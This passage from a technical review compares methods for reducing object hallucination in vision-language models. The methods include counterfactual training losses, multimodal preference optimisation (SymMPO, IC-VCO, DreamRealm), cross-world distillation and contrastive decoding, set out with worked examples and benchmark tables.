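$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \varepsilon_{\text{without } i} - \varepsilon_{\text{with } i}$$

Computing this for every region of every new picture takes many runs, so CXPlain trains a second model to predict the values. To remove a region, Schwab and Karlen suggest replacing its pixels with zeros or with the average value in the data. The models with TE did better than the standard ones. The models with NDE did clearly better than those with TE on Flickr30k, and about as well on MSCOCO.

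This test is close to the training objective. For a phrase, the loss is the negative log-probability, so the importance of its region is

$$\Delta\varepsilon = \log p(\text{phrase} \mid I) - \log p(\text{phrase} \mid I^*)$$

The new losses train the model to increase almost exactly this difference for the correct region. In an invented example, standard BLIP gives "girl" a probability of 0.60 with the whole picture, 0.30 with the girl hidden and 0.25 with a random patch of road hidden. The road's importance (0.88) is higher than the girl's (0.69), so the model fails. If training lowers the probability to 0.05 when the girl is hidden, her importance rises to 2.48 and the model passes. Even then, its caption for the original picture may depend on the same evidence as before.

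The result isn't circular, because the test uses new photographs and a model that avoided nouns whenever it saw a black patch would also react to the random patches. The model must have learned something about which words go with which hidden places. But random patches are a weak comparison, since many will fall on sky or wall. A harder test would cover other objects in the same scene, such as the girl's bicycle.

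Removing regions with a method not used in training would also help. *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs* (2026) measures the effect of a region in a medical image by blurring it and by filling it with an average value, so that the result depends less on the artefacts of either method. If the girl's region still ranked first when blurring or inpainting hid her, the claim about interpretability would be much stronger.

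### Two earlier remedies

Cao and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first, which they call ObjL, is Biten and colleagues' method of training with object lists and swapped objects to even out how often things appear together. The second, ObjMLM, comes from *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Its "whole object masking" hides words in the caption rather than parts of the picture. In "A man training a poodle", for example, it replaces the names of objects with blanks, which the model has to fill in using the picture and the rest of the sentence.

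In their own tests on ordinary MSCOCO pictures, Dai and colleagues found that this reduced the share of captions with an absent object from 10.9% to 9.0%. Hiding words at random reduced it by less than 2% of its value, so it matters that the blanks are objects. On masked pictures the results were much less consistent:

| Model and dataset | Masked phrase named (%): standard / ObjL / ObjMLM | CIDEr on original pictures: standard / ObjL / ObjMLM |
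|---|---|---|
| ClipCap, Flickr30k | 20.45 / 21.18 / 25.37 | 57.09 / 58.13 / 32.42 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | 12.14 / 10.61 / 10.11 | 95.40 / 92.72 / 94.88 |
| BLIP2, Flickr30k | 8.01 / 8.02 / 8.12 | 103.41 / 93.43 / 94.76 |
| ClipCap, MSCOCO | 64.05 / 64.64 / 70.07 | 126.92 / 115.15 / 73.82 |
| BLIP, MSCOCO | 33.70 / 33.07 / 33.90 | 153.39 / 148.00 / 133.67 |
| BLIP2, MSCOCO | 30.28 / 30.26 / 34.84 | 154.17 / 135.42 / 151.51 |

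ObjMLM worked well with BLIP on Flickr30k, where it beat TE, but it made ClipCap name the hidden object more often, and did the same to BLIP2 on MSCOCO. Training a model to fill in blanks can reward guessing, because "A man training a ___" suggests a dog even without a picture. When the mask hid an aeroplane between two buildings, BLIP2 with ObjMLM wrote "Two tall buildings with a plane in the sky", which fits this explanation.

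The comparison may be unfair to ObjMLM as applied to ClipCap. Dai and colleagues used a language model that had already learned to fill in blanks and trained it on up to three million extra captioned pictures, whereas ClipCap uses GPT-2, which learned only to predict the next word. CIDEr fell from 57.09 to 32.42, which suggests that ObjMLM damaged ClipCap's captions in general.

ObjL had little effect on masked pictures except with BLIP, and it lowered CIDEr in five of the six rows. This may be partly because Biten and colleagues remove adjectives before swapping objects, turning "a small black cat" into "a cat" so that no caption describes a small black elephant. That would fit the human ratings on original MSCOCO pictures, where BLIP with ObjL scored almost the same as standard BLIP for faithfulness (1.840 against 1.873) but clearly lower for overall quality (1.300 against 1.593).

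### Larger models and later work

Cao and colleagues also tried BLIP2 with a larger language model of 6.7 billion parameters. On masked MSCOCO pictures its rate was 29.77%, hardly better than the smaller version's 30.28%. TE lowered the larger version's rate to 28.31%, and NDE lowered it to 28.46%. The larger model is still small by present standards, and they say they lacked the computing power to test a bigger one.

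Nobody seems to have published a replication, or a test of these losses on a current VLM. The problem persists in *ReactBench* (2026), which gives examples of models that reason step by step but still name objects that an edit has removed, because the activity or the scene suggests them.

Two later methods apply related ideas to other tasks. *CFPO* (2026) trains models that reason about pictures, and compares the probability of a response with and without the most important regions of the image. The comparison resembles a direct effect because the response is the same in both cases. *CFCamo* (2026) trains a model to find camouflaged objects using pairs of pictures, one with the object and one without. It rewards the model for locating the object in the first picture and for abstaining on the second.

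## Other remedies: preference training and corrections at inference time

Most work on larger VLMs has used one of two other methods. One trains the model on pairs of similar pictures, making a response more likely for the picture that supports it and less likely for the one that doesn't. The other leaves the model unchanged and corrects its word scores as it generates text.

### Comparing responses and comparing pictures

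Most of the training methods build on direct preference optimisation (DPO). It learns from a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to the same picture I and the same question. Let g(y, I) be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response y, compared with a frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+, I) - g(y^-, I)\,]\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

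At the start of training, both values of g are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of "A bicycle by a river" and halves that of "A man by a river", then with β = 0.1 the loss drops to 0.626. Unlike the losses in *See or Guess*, this loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the gap between the two values of g widens.

With only one picture, however, the model could lower this loss by avoiding "man" whatever the picture shows. A second picture removes that option. Suppose an editor replaces the bicycle with a tree, and the model gives these log-probabilities (invented):

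| Picture | "A bicycle by a river" | "A tree by a river" |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | −2 | −5 |
| Tree | −4 | −3 |

Each row has two responses to the same picture, and each column has the same response for two pictures. A model that ignored the picture would have identical rows, so it would get one row right and the other wrong, and neither column would show a difference.

Earlier methods such as mDPO added a column comparison to ordinary DPO, with a cropped or noisy copy as the second picture I\*:

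$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y^+, I) - g(y^+, I^*)\,]\big)$$

This resembles training on a direct effect, since the text stays fixed while the picture changes.

*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out a flaw in earlier methods that apply DPO across two pictures. DPO's derivation assigns each response a reward of βg(y, I) + β log Z(I), where Z(I) is a sum over all possible responses, too large to compute in practice. Z(I) cancels when both responses belong to the same picture. With two pictures, a term c = β[log Z(I) − log Z(I\*)] remains, and the earlier methods leave it out.

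The missing term changes the size of each example's update to the model, but not its direction. At the start of training, the update should be weighted by 0.27 if c is 1 and by 0.73 if c is −1, but the image loss uses 0.50 for both.

Their method, SymMPO, compares across the rows instead. If y is the right response to I and y\* the right response to I\*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[g(y,I)-g(y^*,I)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta[g(y^*,I^*)-g(y,I^*)]\big)$$

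Each comparison now stays within one picture, so Z cancels. The practical difference may be small when a method already uses both columns. In the table, the row differences are 3 and 1 and the column differences are 2 and 2, so both pairs add up to 4. The terms missing from the two columns are c and −c.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the flaw hurts performance in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*. Training with the image loss scored 1.97 points lower than ordinary DPO on one dataset and 0.56 points lower on another. But training with the image loss also leaves out rejected responses, so the missing term may not explain the whole gap.

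### What SymMPO gained

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on 21,400 pictures with questions. One model captioned each picture. Another used the caption to sort the claims in LLaVA's responses into right and wrong, then rewrote them as preferred and rejected responses. Each picture was paired with the most similar photograph in the collection, as measured by CLIP.

These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model, in percentages. DPO, mDPO and SymMPO used the same data:

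| Training | Descriptions naming an absent object | Hallucinated answers (MMHal-Bench) | Accuracy on AMBER | Accuracy on HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 56.2 | 71.8 | 41.71 |
| DPO | 12.9 | 49.0 | 71.3 | 40.21 |
| mDPO | 19.9 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 42.78 |
| SymMPO | 19.5 | 42.7 | 82.6 | 44.28 |

SymMPO did best on the three sets of questions. On free descriptions, the task closest to captioning, ordinary DPO did clearly better than SymMPO. There, SymMPO scored only 0.4 points higher than mDPO, despite correcting the flaw. Liu and colleagues suggest that the captions used to prepare the data lacked fine detail.

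The chosen photographs weren't near-identical either. One printed pair shows two different forests, one with a rocky outcrop and the other with autumn leaves and a fallen log. A model could match the responses to these pictures without noticing any small detail. In another example, the preferred response calls three people at a dinner table a family, so the training can also reward a guess that the picture doesn't confirm.

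### Edited pictures as harder contrasts

Deng and colleagues started from the same data but edited each picture. A VLM planned a small change that would either make a false detail in the rejected response true or alter something the correct response described. An image editor made the change, and the VLM revised only the affected words of the correct response. This produced 19,453 usable pairs. The edited pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 94.72 to the originals, compared with 72.88 for pictures generated from scratch.

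The training method IC-VCO puts both pictures into one prompt and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image." The two responses then have the same input, so Z cancels again. Because people usually supply one picture at a time, the method also trains on single pictures.

The overall scores below average five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. In each pair, the first figure is for generated second pictures and the second is for edited ones:

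| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.14 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 / 60.40 | 64.97 / 66.08 |
| SymMPO, without its ordinary DPO term | 61.50 / 62.11 | 65.88 / 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 / 63.35 | 66.26 / 66.82 |

Edited pictures helped every method, but usually by less than a point. For LLaVA-OneVision, IC-VCO scored only 0.74 points higher than ordinary DPO on the edited data.

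Both models also got worse at AMBER's questions about relations between objects. IC-VCO with edited data lowered LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave's score on them from 74.51 to 70.47. Deng and colleagues note that only 828 of their edits changed a relation. A model may therefore learn to check colours and objects more carefully without getting better at checking relations, such as who is holding what.

### Copying a teacher's reaction to an edit

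In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, argue that a student can match these probabilities without using the part of the picture the teacher uses. Their method, cross-world distillation, therefore shows both models an original picture and an edited version that changes the answer.

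Suppose the bus in the original is red and the editor paints it blue. With the same words written so far, the teacher gives "red" a probability of 0.80 for the original and 0.10 for the edit, a ratio of 8. A student with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40 is right about the original but has a ratio of only 2. The method trains the student to match the teacher on each picture, and a third term compares the ratios themselves:

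$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}} = D_{\text{KL}}(r_S \,\|\, r_T), \qquad r(w) \propto \frac{p(w \mid I)}{p(w \mid I^*)}$$

D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and r_S and r_T are the student's and teacher's ratios, scaled to sum to 1. On a log scale, each ratio is a direct effect with the prefix held at the one written for the original picture, so the student learns to copy the teacher's direct effects.

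As printed, the formula counts all tokens alike, including those that neither model would write. If 100,000 other tokens have ratios near 1, "red" makes up about 0.008% of the teacher's distribution. Unless the code keeps only likely tokens, most of this term concerns irrelevant tokens.

Sun and colleagues made 2,959 pairs and used 2,365 for training and 594 for testing. In the main experiment, the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a hint about the answer. The results for Qwen3.5-4B, in percentages, were:

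| Training | Original right | Edited right | Both right | Average of seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.95 | 79.46 | 47.64 | 77.29 |
| Distillation on originals | 74.75 | 79.97 | 60.61 | 79.81 |
| Both pictures, no ratio term | 72.69 | 81.33 | 59.12 | 79.43 |
| Both pictures, with ratio term | 78.11 | 82.83 | 65.82 | 80.97 |

The share of pairs with both answers right rose by 18.2 points, and distillation on original pictures alone accounted for 13.0 of those points. The full method added the other 5.2. With 594 pairs, that gives a z of about 1.9, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. The method added a similar 5.9 points with a larger model as the teacher and no updated copy, so the extra gain is probably real.

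The untrained model did much better on the edited pictures than on the originals, the reverse of what happened with five-legged dogs. The edits made another plausible option true, and a VLM had filtered out unclear ones. The test therefore measures whether a model changes its answer when the picture clearly changes, but not whether it can resist a strong expectation.

Sun and colleagues also asked questions unrelated to the edit, to check that the model hadn't just learned to change its answers. The model scored 73.60% on these with the full method, compared with 59.86% before training.

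### Editing the picture to fit the mistake

Unlike the methods above, *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures that target the trained model's own errors. It collects wrong answers to which the model assigns high probability, then edits the picture to make each one true. For a picture of a small red block, the wrong answer about its size was "Large", so the editor enlarged the block. The model is then trained to answer "Small" for the original and "Large" for the edited picture.

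To find such answers, Cui and colleagues sampled Qwen3.5-9B's responses many times and listed alternative values for the detail in question. They kept the wrong answers to which the model gave the highest probability. Of 96,320 candidates for editing, 28,960 passed automatic checks and human review. About half of these were counting questions.

The training compares both rows and columns of the table of pictures and responses. It uses the model's average log-probability per token, S, without a frozen copy. For n matching pairs, the two losses are

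$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{row}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{S_{ij}}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{col}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log\frac{e^{S_{jj}}}{\sum_i e^{S_{ij}}}$$

If the bicycle table held such averages, then before averaging, its rows would contribute 0.05 and 0.31, and each column would contribute 0.13. A third term raises the probability of the matching responses. The losses don't use DPO's rewards, so they avoid the problem with Z.

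Cui and colleagues also trained the model on simpler versions of the data. MMVP consists of pairs of similar pictures, and a pair counts only if both answers are right. All figures are percentages:

| Training data | HallusionBench accuracy | MMVP pairs right | Hallucinated answers (MMHal-Bench) | Descriptions naming an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.95 | 63.33 | 47.92 | 30.33 |
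| Original pictures only | 61.82 | 62.67 | 35.42 | 11.00 |
| Edits not based on errors | 69.35 | 69.33 | 34.38 | 8.00 |
| Edits based on observed errors | 73.87 | 74.00 | 30.21 | 13.33 |
| Edits based on all collected errors | 78.21 | 74.67 | 27.08 | 8.67 |

Edits that matched the model's mistakes helped the model answer questions, especially on HallusionBench. For descriptions, original pictures alone brought most of the improvement, and edits unrelated to the model's errors did as well as the full method. In SymMPO, the extra pictures also helped more with questions than with descriptions. The description score doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can improve it by mentioning fewer objects.

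The held-out pictures test more directly whether the model follows an edit. On 1,922 edited pictures, accuracy rose from 62.17% to 64.36%, a gain that could be due to chance (z of about 1.4). On 3,078 originals, it rose from 66.44% to 70.76%. The training clearly improved the model, but there is little sign that it improved more on edited pictures than on originals.

### Correcting the scores while the model writes

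Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which Leng and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no training. At each step the model scores the next word twice with the same prefix, once with the clear picture I and once with a noisy copy I′. If ℓ(w) is the raw score of word w, the corrected score is

$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(w) = \ell(w \mid I) + \gamma\,\big[\ell(w \mid I) - \ell(w \mid I')\big]$$

The bracket is a direct effect on the raw score, and γ sets how much weight it gets. Suppose the picture shows an empty bench by a river, the prefix is "A" and γ is 1 (the scores are invented):

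| Next word | Clear picture | Noisy picture | Difference | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | 5.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| "bench" | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| "lamp" | 0.0 | −8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Without the correction, "man" scores highest. Its score is almost as high when the picture is barely visible, probably because many captions begin with "A man". A clear picture therefore adds little to its score, and with the correction "bench" scores higher.

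VCD would otherwise choose "lamp", which is very unlikely with either picture, because of the large difference between its two scores. To prevent this, VCD considers only words whose probability with the clear picture is at least a set fraction of the top word's. If that fraction is one tenth, a word needs a score of at least 2.7 here, which excludes "lamp".

The correction works when a false word comes from habits of language, but it can backfire when the word comes from the scenery. If the river makes the model write "man", noise that hides the river might lower the score for "man" to 2.0. Its corrected score would then be 8.0, and VCD would favour the false word even more strongly. In the *CONCOR* test, the same kind of comparison favoured an absent object more often than the true one, which suggests that this risk is real.

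Results on POPE show the same pattern for one model. *Treble Counterfactual VLMs* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports VCD's scores on POPE's hardest question set, in which half the questions ask about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 76.03% to 77.31%, mainly because the model recognised more of the objects that were present. The published accuracy and recall imply that false "yes" answers rose from about 25% to 32% of the questions about absent objects. For InstructBLIP, they fell from about 38% to 31%.

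VCD can also suppress a justified inference. When a model is asked whether someone is riding the horse in the masked photograph of a jump with the rider hidden, the horse's pose supports "yes", but that pose may still be recognisable through the noise. If "yes" scores 3.0 with the clear picture and 2.9 with the noisy one, while "no" scores 2.5 and 1.5 because the clear picture shows no person, the corrected scores are 3.1 for "yes" and 3.5 for "no". The correction then changes a sensible "yes" to a wrong "no".

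### Whether the causal versions measure direct effects

Later methods describe this kind of correction in causal terms. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, keep the picture but disturb the model's attention. Their method, CausalMM, replaces the attention weights in the image encoder with random, uniform, reversed or shuffled ones, and does much the same in the language model, except for shuffling. If ℓ_v and ℓ_t are the scores after these two changes, the combined correction is

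$$\ell(w) + \gamma\,\big[(\ell(w) - \ell_v(w)) + (\ell(w) - \ell_t(w))\big]$$

This has the same form as VCD, with two comparisons instead of one. Each difference is the effect of an intervention on attention, not the natural direct effect of the picture, because the model still receives the whole picture. If uniform attention leaves the score for "man" unchanged, the word doesn't depend on which patches the model weighted most, but it may still depend on what the patches contain.

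Zhou and colleagues treat the model's built-in expectations as a confounder, a hidden common cause that distorts a comparison, and adjust for them statistically. In a trained model, those expectations are part of the weights. Rerunning the model with changed attention leaves the weights the same, so comparing the two runs gives the effect of the change without any adjustment.

Treble Counterfactual VLMs uses the term "natural direct effect" explicitly. Li and colleagues write the output as Y(t, v, F(t, v)), where t is the text, v the picture and F the model's combination of the two. With v\* as the altered picture, the standard definition holds F at its value for v\*, while theirs lets it change:

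$$\text{Standard: } Y(t, v, F(t, v^*)) - Y(t, v^*, F(t, v^*))$$

$$\text{Li and colleagues: } Y(t, v, F(t, v)) - Y(t, v^*, F(t, v^*))$$

The second formula is the total effect of changing the picture, which for the black poodle was more than twice the direct effect. The paper's formula for the direct effect of the text has the same problem. The standard version would also be hard to compute, because a typical VLM has no separate path that carries the picture without combining it with the text.

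In practice, Li and colleagues mask pictures at random, record how the model's internal vectors change, and find the main direction of change across many pictures. They find a similar direction for text by comparing true captions with false ones written by a language model. They then use both directions to adjust the model while it answers. None of these measurements gives the effect of a picture on a particular word.

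The method can work even if the label is wrong. On POPE's easiest questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.49% to 89.10%, compared with 86.84% for VCD. CausalMM improved scores on three versions of POPE by an average of 5.37%. These gains suggest that the corrections are useful in practice, but they don't show that the methods have separated the effects of image and text.

### What each approach costs

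Editing is slow but not very expensive. Deng and colleagues needed about 14 seconds per picture on one GPU, or about 76 hours for their 19,453 pairs. Sun and colleagues paid 643 yuan for editing, about 0.22 yuan per usable pair. DreamRealm's image generation and human review cost at least 0.24 yuan per approved edit, because most of the edits failed a check. These figures exclude training and the VLMs that plan and check the edits. Cui and colleagues trained on eight H100 GPUs, while Sun and colleagues' training runs took only a few hours.

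Once trained, the model runs at its normal speed. VCD needs no computation in advance, but it runs the language model twice for every word, and CausalMM's combined version runs it three times. If VCD's second run adds one GPU-second per description (an invented figure), the extra GPU time would match what Deng and colleagues spent on editing after about 273,000 descriptions. Training is therefore a better fit than VCD for a busy service, but not for occasional use. The directions in Treble Counterfactual VLMs can be calculated in advance, so applying them should add little computation.

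DreamRealm's tests include a useful comparison of preference training (SymMPO) and correction at inference time (VCD), because both used the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. VCD's descriptions named an absent object 44.33% of the time, compared with 15.67% for SymMPO's. But VCD scored higher on HallusionBench, at 55.54% to SymMPO's 51.02%.

The same tests show how much scores depend on the judge. Cui and colleagues counted 56.25% of SymMPO's answers on MMHal-Bench as hallucinations, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 42.7% on the same 96 questions.

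### Tests on hidden and edited pictures

Cross-world distillation and DreamRealm were tested most directly on edited pictures, with 594 pairs and 1,922 pictures. These were made by the same processes as the training data, so results could differ with another editor or with edits that remove an object entirely. SymMPO was tested on general benchmarks, although one of them, HallusionBench, includes some edited pictures. The POPE results for VCD and Treble Counterfactual VLMs come from ordinary photographs. CausalMM also improved scores on VLind-Bench, which tests whether models rely on language habits and includes pictures that contradict common knowledge.

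There is much less evidence about hidden regions. IC-VCO was tested on R-Bench, which uses corrupted pictures. With edited training data, IC-VCO raised LLaVA-OneVision's two R-Bench scores by 0.52 and 0.12 points, while all the other training methods lowered both. But noise or distortion across a whole picture differs from a mask over one object. Liu and colleagues tried completely black pictures as the second picture in SymMPO's training. SymMPO did worse with them than with similar, noisy or generated pictures, probably because a black picture gives the model nothing meaningful to describe.

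Sun and colleagues came closest to testing whether a model reports missing evidence. They gradually blurred the region that contained the answer and offered "I can't see it" as an option. After ordinary distillation, the student's preference for that option changed with the blur in almost the same way as the untrained model's did. The published result doesn't cover the cross-world version.
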